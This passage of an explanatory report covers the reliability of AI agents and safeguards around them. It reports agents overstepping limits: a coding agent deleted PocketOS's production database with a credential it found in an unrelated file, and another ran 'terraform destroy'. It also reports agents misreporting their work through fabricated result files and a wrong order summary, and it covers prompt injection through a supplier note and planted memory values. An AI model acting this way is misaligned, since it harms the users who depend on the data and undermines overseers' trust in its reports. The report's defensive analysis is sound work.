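Sinha and colleagues also tested whether later steps are as reliable as earlier ones, using a task that was difficult only because of its length. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

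The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Although this measure counts only new mistakes, accuracy still declined as the runs continued. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

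With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so increasing model size mostly overcame the effect of length. These models still made more mistakes when their history contained errors. But Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

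Gemma3-12B also became more accurate when the researchers gave it fewer of its recent turns. This works for a running total because the latest answer contains everything the model needs, but a bank's assistant that dropped early turns might lose the customer's instruction about which payment to keep. Telling models to recheck their work was less effective. The Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

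Self-conditioning doesn't change the share of runs without mistakes, because those runs contain no earlier mistakes to imitate. It makes further mistakes more likely in runs that already contain one, so the real recovery rate may be lower than the rate measured after a single planted error. An agent built on a reasoning model may avoid the effect, but the evidence comes from one family of models on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures in three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in those tasks is subjective.

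### Counting, copying and recognising duplicates

A single error rate can hide which part of a step is failing. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with its reasoning mode off. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two numbers, keep count of the records and say whether the code had appeared before. An assistant moving regular payments does similar work when it copies amounts, tracks how many payments are left and checks whether it has already set one up.

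In 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the model made no counting errors. It got the code or sum wrong in about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps, with no clear increase over time. It became less reliable at recognising duplicates, and its rate of first errors rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Part of this rise came from the test's design, because codes could reappear after 150 or 300 records only late in a run. But the model also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once before step 200 and 39 times after it. An assistant that misses a duplicate could set up the same payment twice, and one that mistakes a new code for a duplicate could leave a payment out.

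Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record. Counting, which had been perfect, now failed in all 20 runs, but the text had no detectable effect on copying or adding. In another test, Serval added 10 to one count in the model's earlier output, and the model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. Stating the true count before every record corrected the error within two steps in all 20 runs.

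With the same reminder, the irrelevant text caused no counting failures in 20 runs, compared with 15 without it. A single reminder was less dependable. Of the 15 runs that received one after their first counting error, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again. More context could also do harm, because when Serval repeated the full rules before each record, the model mishandled duplicates within the first 25 steps in all 8 runs.

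These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode off, and the reminders came from a program that already had the right count. The bank has such a program for payments. Ordinary code can count the payments the assistant has moved and reject duplicates, so the model should not have to do either.

### Retrying after a failed attempt

When an attempt fails, an agent often tries again with the failed attempt still in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this by giving the first attempt a success probability of *p₀* and later ones a lower probability of *p₁*. The probability of success within *K* attempts is:

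1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Yang applied the formula to published results from Verdent, a coding agent. Verdent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula implies that later attempts succeed 11% of the time. If each attempt has eight steps, the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high after a failed attempt.

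This is weak evidence that keeping the old attempt in context caused the shortfall. Yang calculated *p₁* from the 81.2%, so the formula had to match that figure. Problems that an agent fails on the first attempt also tend to be harder, which lowers later success rates even with a clean context. In an example Yang reports, another coding agent, USEagent, started fresh each time and solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been expected to solve 86.7% within five. The Verdent results therefore can't show how much of the shortfall came from the context.

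Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of context directly in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible tool calls, the models assigned a 6% probability to the one that would fail. Once that failed call and its error message were in the context, the probability rose to 54%. The call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, because models tend to copy text in their context. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Instructing the models not to repeat the call did not help.

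Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry, but in Gumaan's tests this produced the largest number of exact repeats, because the same context led to the same output. Some randomness would vary the output more, but a stale page that caused the failure would still be there on the next attempt. A fresh context therefore needs new information, such as a description of the failure or the results of a different search.

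### How an error message reaches the model

Larger models can have the opposite problem and give up on calls they should repeat. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how open models respond to failed tool calls. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the right response was to repeat the call, but five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so at most 37% of the time.

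The next tests varied how the error was presented to the model. Most models responded better when a note restated the error outside the tool's result. Most also improved with an added instruction to retry, correct the call, or stop and tell the user. But removing the failed call from the history could make the response worse. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a permanent error in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, but in only 2% when a note replaced the failed call. When the failed call stayed in the history and the note followed in a new user message, it stopped in every case. Two Llama models had this problem. Averaged over the other models, replacing the failed call and keeping it worked almost equally well in the synthetic tests.

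Better responses to errors did not always lead to more completed tasks. Keeping the failed call and adding a note raised success on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. The same change had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that scores the final state of longer tasks. In a small test where a coding agent lacked permission to fetch the data it needed, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note. It reported the problem in only 7 runs without the note, and wrote a file of made-up results in 5.

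The software that wrote the notes had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was given the exact type did 17 to 19 points better. A harness that runs the tools is better placed to label their errors. Woo and colleagues also warn that advice to retry can cause duplicate write actions, so the harness should check whether an action such as a payment went through before it lets the model try again.

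### Wrong conclusions in notes and handoffs

A new run starts without the old run's mistakes, unless the agent has saved them. Suppose the assistant sees that a customer pays J. Marsh $900 a month and guesses that this is rent. It saves the note "Rent: $900 monthly to J. Marsh" without marking it as a guess. In a later run, the customer asks it to stop every payment except her rent. The assistant finds the note beside her account records, so it keeps paying Marsh and cancels the payment to her landlord.

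*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how errors build up by planting wrong values in an agent's memory. The planted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 80% of these values were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The agent quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers, so a check only for whether each answer had a supporting record would have passed nearly all of them. The test used one model and 20 scenes.

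Updating the memory may not remove the mistake. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a model that repeatedly rewrites its notes can keep false claims from the previous version. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains that a false rule can also produce its own evidence, because it shapes the agent's later runs and the agent uses those runs to write the next version of the rule. If the bank's assistant has noted that lost cards should be cancelled, its case history will soon contain many cancellations that seem to confirm the rule.

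Accurate notes can also mislead an agent. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model that compared the runs traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed. The note was wrong in 20% of the failures. In others, the agent misused a valid note or applied it to a case the note did not cover.

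When several agents work in sequence, one agent's conclusion becomes part of the next one's context. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows invented figures through a chain of agents that write financial analysis. One agent calculates "an 8.3% YoY increase" from an invented number. The arithmetic is right, but a later agent that sees only the percentage cannot look up the number behind it. At the first handoff, 24.6% of false claims escaped detection, rising to 89.3% by the last. A check at the end reduced the share of false claims that survived the whole chain only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%. So checks are more useful at the first handoff, while the original figure is still visible.

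*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found that a message from an earlier agent can pull the next one towards the sender's particular wrong answer, even when the receiving agent has enough evidence to find the right one. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) notes that later agents may amplify a false claim, but may also soften or correct it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls it a false consensus when a false claim's adoption among the agents stays above a set level for several rounds. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they all read the same note, so a reviewer should count independent sources rather than agents.

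### Running a long job in stages

With an error rate of 2% per step, an assistant has a 67% chance of completing a 20-step job without a mistake. Splitting the job into four runs of five steps doesn't change that chance if the error rate stays the same, but it helps if each run is checked before the next one starts. If the check catches 80% of wrong results and the assistant repeats each run until it passes, about 92% of jobs would end correctly.

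That figure assumes that each repeat is independent and that the assistant takes no write actions until the check passes. The check also has to use a different source, or it would miss errors from a stale page.

After a failure, the harness should start a fresh context with the customer's request, the current state of her accounts and a short description of what went wrong. It should leave out the model's earlier reasoning. The bank should test versions with and without the failed call, because the better choice depends on the model. Gumaan's small models copied the failed call, while some of Woo and colleagues' Llama models failed to stop without it. If the harness has nothing new to add to the context, it should escalate the case instead of trying again.

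The assistant should also reread the policy and the live record just before each write action and whenever the customer corrects something. This is better than rereading after a fixed number of steps. At 2% per step, 17% of runs without recovery would contain an error by step 9, but the write action might come at step 8, before a reread scheduled for step 9. The new copy should replace the old one so that the two cannot conflict. Serval's results suggest adding a short, exact statement, such as "7 of 12 payments moved, old account open", rather than repeating all the rules.

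The assistant should save each fact with its source and a label showing whether it observed or inferred the fact. The note about Marsh would then read "$900 monthly to J. Marsh, from account record, 3 March, purpose unknown". The harness can block an irreversible action based on an inferred fact, or on one whose source has since changed. When the assistant updates its notes, it should work from the sources, not from its previous summary. When it hands a case to another agent, it should include the IDs of the records it based its conclusions on.

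These links help only if someone or something follows them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes notes that link to the run they came from, so the agent can check whether the evidence supports them. But Nakayashiki's agents rarely opened such records unprompted, so the harness should fetch the linked source automatically before irreversible actions.

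## Limiting what a wrong decision can do when it is carried out

How much harm a wrong decision does depends largely on what the software carrying it out allows. The bank's assistant can do only as much damage as its card tools permit. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, could do far more. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), it deleted the company's live database with one request.

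### One request at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted about 30 hours later. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, it found login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

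To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent a delete request with the volume's identifier, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, the live records that customers depended on. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

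As in the lost-card example, the request was well formed and the credential was valid, so no check on the request's form would have stopped it. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost because they were written on different days. Crane's post describes restoring a three-month-old backup, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* likewise reports a partial backup with significant gaps. On 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway had since recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your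 AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is back with "all their data". The claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which many headlines called a confession, is not evidence of how the agent reached its decision. A language model answers such a question by producing plausible text from its context, which by then contained the rules, the deletion and a question from an angry user.

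The explanation could still be right. The agent may have assumed without checking that the volume belonged only to staging, which would fit what it did. But it may equally never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. Records from before the deletion, such as which files the agent opened and whether it looked up the volume, would be better evidence than the explanation.

Crane considers the rules the agent quoted consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own project's rules, which included a ban on destructive commands that nobody had requested. This written ban did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that the software receiving the request has to enforce such rules, and this case supports his conclusion.

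### Narrow permissions

Crane complains that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation page did not make the choice clear. PocketOS's token had the widest scope available.

A narrower token of the kind Abdelwahab describes might not have helped. Web domains normally belong to the live site, so a token for managing them could need access to production. If it allowed every operation there, it could still delete the production volume. Permissions have to limit which operations a credential allows as well as where it works, so a token for changing domains should allow only that.

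The bank's safest option is to withhold a permission entirely. If the assistant has a tool for freezing cards but none for cancelling them, a flawed page cannot lead to a cancellation. The harness should also hold the credentials and attach them to approved requests, so that the model never sees them. Limiting the assistant's own credentials achieves little if it can open a file containing someone else's, as the PocketOS agent did when it lacked a suitable token.

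Railway now recommends that agents connect through a server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong object or for the wrong reason, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. For example, if a bank gives its assistant a tool to cancel cards in fraud cases, the assistant can also use it when there is no fraud.

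### Seeing the effects before they happen

A similar deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online community for machine-learning engineers, began with incomplete information about what existed. The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* relays the account of the community's operator, Alexey Grigorev, from another outlet. Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to move one website onto the same infrastructure as another when he noticed that a tracking file was missing.

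The agent was working with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and without that file it treats existing resources as absent. Grigorev uploaded the file, expecting the agent to repair the setup with it. The agent instead announced that it would run "terraform destroy", the command that removes everything on the list, and deleted what the file tracked. Terraform could not have deleted those resources before the file was restored, because it had no record of them.

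Terraform can also do a dry run that lists what a command would create, change or delete, without making those changes. Code can read that list and stop the command if it would delete a live resource during a job that should only add resources. Railway has a similar feature that collects changes for review and applies them only when the user deploys them. The PocketOS agent bypassed it by sending its request directly to the API.

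A dry run can show the effects correctly without exposing the mistake. For the lost card, it would show the status changing from active to cancelled, which is what the old policy page requires. The state of the system may also change between the dry run and the real run, so the software should execute the exact plan that passed the check and refuse if anything in it has changed. Payments and emails are harder to test with a dry run because part of their effect happens in someone else's system.

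### Right when decided, wrong when carried out

Some actions go wrong even though the decision was right at the time. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, separate six times in the life of a decision. In this invented example, the bank's assistant schedules a payment to a customer's builder:

| Time | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone writes down the evidence | 1 September: the customer saves the builder's account details |
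| Someone last verifies it | 20 September: the builder confirms them |
| The agent decides | 30 September: the assistant schedules the payment |
| The last chance to revise passes | 3 October, noon |
| Software carries out the action | 3 October, 3 pm |
| Someone observes the outcome | 6 October: the builder reports that no money has arrived |

Merimi and colleagues assume that a fact changes at a constant rate λ. If *f* is the time from the last check to the decision and *a* is the time from the decision to the action, the probability that the fact still holds when the software acts is:

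e^(−λ × (f + a))

If a fact changes at 1% a day, is checked 10 days before the decision, and is acted on 3 days after it, the probability is e^(−0.13), or 88%. Verifying the details at the moment of decision would reduce *f* to zero but raise the probability only to e^(−0.03), or 97%. Merimi and colleagues call this upper limit the freshness ceiling, because no amount of checking before the decision can raise it. The limit falls when an action depends on several facts, to 86% for five independent facts that each change at this rate.

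Far fewer than 1% of bank details change each day, and real changes often come in bursts or on dates known in advance, so the formula is most useful for comparing remedies. Checking the builder's details again at noon on 3 October would leave a gap of only three hours, and the probability that they were still correct would be 99.9%. A freeze carried out seconds after the decision has almost no gap, so the ceiling matters mainly for scheduled payments, orders, bookings and long jobs.

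### Getting later news to an earlier decision

Rechecking the original facts does not always reveal the problem. In an example from the study, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces emergency works at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. The restaurant's entry still gives the same opening hours and rating, and the announcement does not mention the restaurant or the district.

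Merimi and colleagues propose a decision ledger, which stores each open decision with its times, its evidence and background facts such as which substation supplies the district. Software compares each new announcement with the ledger and attaches it to the three decisions it matches best. Just before the last chance to revise, the model reads the attached news and either keeps its choice or switches. If π is the share of decisions that should change, the model's final accuracy is:

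(1 − π) × K + π × (ρ × S + (1 − ρ) × L)

Here *K* is the probability that the model keeps a choice that should stand, and ρ is the probability that the decisive news reaches the decision it affects. *S* is the probability that the model makes a needed switch when it has that news, and *L* is the probability that it does so without the news.

The main test used 128 fictional decisions, half of which should have changed. The researchers compared several ways of matching news to decisions, including the three keyword searches below. The last search used "watch conditions" that a model had written at the time of the decision. These described events that would spoil the plan and named everything the plan depended on. The test also included 96 chances for an irrelevant background fact to send a notice to the wrong decision.

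| What the search compared news with | Decisive news delivered | Misdirected notices (of 96) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 accuracy | Qwen3-235B accuracy | Ministral 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news delivered | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Request and evidence | 62.5% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same plus all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same plus watch conditions | 92.2% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |

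The first row follows from the design of the test, since a model that gets no news keeps every choice and half of the choices should stand. Once decisive news arrived, the models switched in at least 90.6% of cases, so when a change was needed, the main problem was getting the news to the model. Given only news related to their choice, the two weaker models also wrongly abandoned every plan affected by a disruption that would end before the activity began, while Claude kept all of those plans.

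Code can compare the dates instead. In a separate test of 75 decisions, a rule that discarded news of disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% with or without the rule.

Real announcements are longer and vaguer than these invented ones, and the ledger treats all of them as true. Treating every message as true would be dangerous for payments, because a false message about a supplier's new bank details is a common form of fraud. The bank could use incoming news to put a payment on hold, but never to change the recipient.

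### Testing the facts in the same step as the write

A precondition is something that must be true before a write action can go ahead. For example, the harness might send a request to cancel a card only if the card is active, the assistant used the current version of the policy, and the customer has named a transaction she does not recognise. In the original lost-card case, the second and third conditions would each have stopped the cancellation.

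Where possible, the database should test the conditions and make the change as one operation. Otherwise, the assistant may read a balance of $900, and another payment may take $400 before the assistant sends $800. When the facts are in different systems, such as a policy store and a card database, a single operation is not possible, and the next best option is to reread the policy just before the write.

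A precondition would also have tested the belief the PocketOS agent later described. If Railway had required every delete request to name the volume's environment, a request that named staging would have failed. But preconditions cover only the facts someone thought to list, and a test against an outdated record can pass when it should fail.

### Repairing a stored record before acting

The bank can list in advance the facts that a card cancellation depends on. Such a list is harder to write for a coding agent that does varied work and relies on notes from earlier tasks. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that identifies which of those notes an action depends on and corrects any that are wrong.

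When the agent proposes a write action, StateWise removes or changes one stored record at a time and has the model plan again. If the proposed action changes, the action depended on that record. If the record is about what the developer wants, StateWise then asks the developer whether it is right. Otherwise, it checks the record against the live system with a read-only call. It replaces a wrong value in the agent's memory and keeps the old value and the evidence as history. The agent plans again from the corrected memory, and a final check compares the new action with the records, safety rules and permissions. If a record the action needs is still in doubt, the agent stops.

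In one example, an outdated note describes a shared code branch as unprotected, and the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise finds that the branch is now protected and corrects the note. The agent then submits its change for review instead.

Peng and colleagues tested StateWise with GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding cases, including 25 in which the right response was to stop. With correct records, the ordinary agent handled 80.7% of cases correctly and safely. One wrong record reduced this to 38.7%, and the agent took an unsafe action in 42.7% of cases. Removing the wrong record cut unsafe actions to 9.3%, but only 45.3% of cases succeeded because the agent lacked information it needed. With StateWise, the agent succeeded in 93.3% of cases and took no unsafe actions, though the true rate of unsafe actions could still be as high as about 2%.

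Repairing the record cannot explain the whole gain, because 93.3% is also higher than the ordinary agent's score with correct records. Planning again and checking the final action may have helped too. Testing StateWise on correct records would separate these effects. The researchers removed its components one at a time, and when they removed either the validity check or the repair step, the agent completed none of the tasks that required an action. Those versions still succeeded in about 15% to 17% of cases, which is close to the share in which stopping was right. They seem to have stopped in almost every case, so this comparison shows little about how much each step improves the agent's judgement.

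Simpler measures did worse than StateWise. In another 150 cases with wrong records, an agent told to refresh relevant information did so in 105, but it succeeded in only 42.0% of the 150 and acted unsafely in 15.3%. StateWise succeeded in 88.7% of cases of this kind. Its corrections also lasted in 29 of 32 four-task sequences, where the agent completed all three later tasks correctly after everything except its stored memory had been reset.

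Each test case had only one defective record, and a program played the developer. An agent's memory may contain two copies of the same wrong fact, and removing just one might leave the action unchanged and hide that copy's influence. StateWise also needs a reliable way to verify each kind of record. For the note that wrongly labelled payments to J. Marsh as rent, the bank's database could confirm the amount but not what the payments were for, so the assistant would have to ask the customer.

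### Limits on amount and rate

A cap of 20 cancellations an hour limits how many customers an outdated page can harm before somebody notices, although it does not make any single cancellation right. If nobody notices for six hours, the assistant can wrongly cancel at most 120 cards. The bank should apply the cap across all conversations and copies of the assistant. Otherwise, a hundred simultaneous conversations could each stay under the cap while together exceeding it.

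Limits should be based on how much an action affects rather than on the number of requests. The PocketOS agent needed only one request, so a limit of one deletion an hour would not have stopped it. An agent may also respond to a rejected $2,000 transfer by sending two of $1,000, so the daily total per customer and recipient should be limited too. But a limit based on ordinary days would block correct card cancellations if thousands of customers needed new cards on the same afternoon after a theft of card data at a large shop.

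### Delay before an action takes effect

When the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, Railway gave users of its website 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces the same 48 hours for the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups. The delay protects data only if the agent has no other command that skips it.

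A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. A deleted database brings down a website within seconds, so 48 hours is more than enough time to notice. If the bank's assistant cancels a customer's monthly rent payment, nobody may notice until the rent is due, weeks after a 48-hour delay would have ended. The bank should tell the customer about the pending change immediately and base the length of the delay on how long people usually take to notice such mistakes.

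For a lost card, the assistant could freeze it immediately and schedule the cancellation for two days later. With the costs used earlier, this is cheaper than escalating every case only if customers or staff catch more than three-quarters of wrong cancellations in those two days. The delay also adds to the time between decision and action, so the system should recheck the preconditions for cancellation when the delay ends.

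### Duplicate requests with different wording

The usual protection against paying twice after a timeout is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. If the payment system receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate payments in ordinary software because a retry is an exact copy of the first request. A model may reword its retry, changing "October rent" to "Rent for October". If the model invents the key, or the harness calculates it from the text of the request, the second attempt gets a new key and the customer pays twice. The harness should therefore create one key for each payment the customer has asked for, save it before the first attempt, and use it for every retry, even after a restart or when another agent takes over.

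A key calculated from the recipient and amount would stay the same if the wording changed, but it would also block a customer who really wants to send a friend $50 twice. A retry may also have the same key but a new amount. The payment system should reject that request and report the conflict, because neither paying the new amount nor returning the old confirmation would be safe. Many systems delete keys after a set time, so before a late retry the harness should check whether the original payment went through.

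### Compensation and backups

When a system cannot undo an action, it may be able to compensate with another one, such as a refund for a wrong charge. For a job with many steps, designers can pair each step with one that counteracts it. If moving a customer's regular payments fails at the 14th step, the harness works backwards, cancelling each new payment and restoring the old one. Ordinary code should carry out this repair from a log, since a model planning the repair may read the same flawed page that caused the problem.

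Compensation does not always fully undo an action. A recipient may already have spent the money, a late fee may remain, or a customer may already have read an alarming email. The compensating step can also fail, so the system has to record which steps it has reversed and escalate if it cannot finish. Designers should write and test compensating steps before they give an agent the tool whose actions those steps reverse.

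Backups are the last protection for data, but PocketOS spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether it could recover its recent data. Crane found that deleting a Railway volume also deleted the backups stored with it. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request made backups look unavailable on the website, although Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disasters. A company should keep at least one copy that the agent's credentials cannot delete. It should also practise restoring that copy, to learn how long it takes and how much recent data is missing.

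Restoring a whole database is a better way to undo a deletion than to undo a single wrong decision. If the bank restored last night's card database to reverse one cancellation, it would also erase every correct change since, and the card network might still refuse the old card. If a mistake goes unnoticed for a month, recent backups will contain it. The bank therefore also needs a history of changes to each card and account, so that it can correct one customer's records without changing anyone else's.

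## Placing human reviewers where they can change the outcome

The bank's 1.2% error limit for cancelling cards assumed that the person who takes over a case always decides correctly. In practice, that person may have a long queue, a minute or two per case and a screen that repeats the model's conclusion. The number of wrong cancellations reviewers prevent depends on when they see a case, what they see and how many similar cases they have just approved.

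### Five points at which a person can step in

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most of the developers work at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. A bank cannot watch thousands of conversations live, but people can still intervene at five points.

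| Point | What the person sees | Time available | Errors they can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the source documents | The policy page and the decision behind it | Days or weeks | Outdated, incomplete or contradictory pages |
| Answering a clarifying question | The question, plus what they know about their own situation | Seconds or minutes | Missing or wrong facts about the customer |
| Approving an action | Whatever the approval screen displays | Often under a minute | A wrong card or amount, but a flawed source only if the screen exposes it |
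| Stopping an action during a delay | A notice of the pending change | Hours or days | Changes that the customer does not want or expect |
| Auditing finished cases | The full record and the outcome | As long as the auditor needs | Any error that left a trace, though too late to undo an irreversible action |

The owner of the lost-card policy can prevent the most errors, because withdrawing the old page protects every later customer. But the owner never sees individual cases, so she cannot notice that the assistant has misread a hotel charge or picked the wrong card. An approver can catch both mistakes, but corrects only one case at a time.

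The customer knows which transactions she made, but she doesn't know the bank's policy. If the assistant asks "Shall I cancel your card?" when the policy doesn't call for it, she will probably agree. She can answer "Do you recognise these three payments?" from what she knows. Clarifying questions should therefore ask for facts, and the bank's policy should determine what the assistant does with the answers.

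A notice sent during a delay works best when it describes the consequence. "We will permanently cancel your card on Thursday at 10 am" gives the customer a reason to object, unlike "We are processing your request." An audit comes too late to help that customer, but an auditor who finds that the same page led to several wrong cancellations can prevent the next one.

### How an approver repeats the model's mistake

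Suppose the bank requires an employee to approve each cancellation. The screen reads: "Customer reports lost card. Policy requires immediate cancellation. Approve?" The employee can see that the customer reported a lost card and that the policy, as described, requires cancelling it. But the description comes from the old page, and the screen doesn't show that a newer one exists or that nobody asked about recent transactions. The employee will probably approve, because they are relying on the same faulty context as the model.

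After Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommended senior review of AI-assisted changes to critical systems. A senior engineer may recognise bad advice from experience, but seniority does not help if the review screen does not show the source and its date.

The model's summary can also misreport what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The correct information was available in the browser view next to the wrong summary.

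A link to the source helps, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then saw a retrieval-augmented assistant's answers and citations and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the assistant's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The result is still a warning for the bank, because an approver who opens the link and reads the old policy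 page will find that it does support cancelling the card.

### What the approval screen should show

The best evidence on what to show approvers comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver can't tell from the final request that the file contains the raw rows.

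The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
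| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have reduced forbidden approvals further, by 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. It had no visible benefit when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the two fullest screens. The volunteers also knew they were in a study, and half the requests they judged were forbidden. An employee who sees one wrong cancellation in 20 may be less alert.

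For a lost card, the approval screen should contain four things:

- **The source passage.** The sentences that the assistant relied on, with a link to the whole page.
- **Its date and status.** When the policy took effect, when somebody last checked it and whether a newer version exists.
- **Conflicting or missing evidence.** For example: "The current policy requires a 48-hour freeze unless the customer has unrecognised transactions. The assistant has not asked about transactions."
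- **The effect of the action.** For example: "This permanently cancels the card. Five subscriptions charge it. A freeze would also block new payments, and staff could lift it."

Ordinary code should take this information from the policy store and the card database, because a description written by the model could repeat the model's mistake. Hossain and colleagues similarly build their statements from a record of the agent's actual tool calls. In a separate test, their software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so reviewers would have received no warning about roughly one in nine.

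Conflicting evidence is the hardest of the four to supply, since the original search may have missed it. The harness needs a second search that doesn't depend on the model's query, such as fetching every current page labelled "card cancellation". If code can establish that the assistant used a withdrawn page, it should block the action automatically, leaving the approver more time for conflicts that code cannot settle.

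A longer account of the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for this evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of presenting an agent's finished work to another 12 people. Participants detected the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. In a third study, also with 12 people, a new interface helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Participants who missed an error were more confident than before.

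### Approving out of habit

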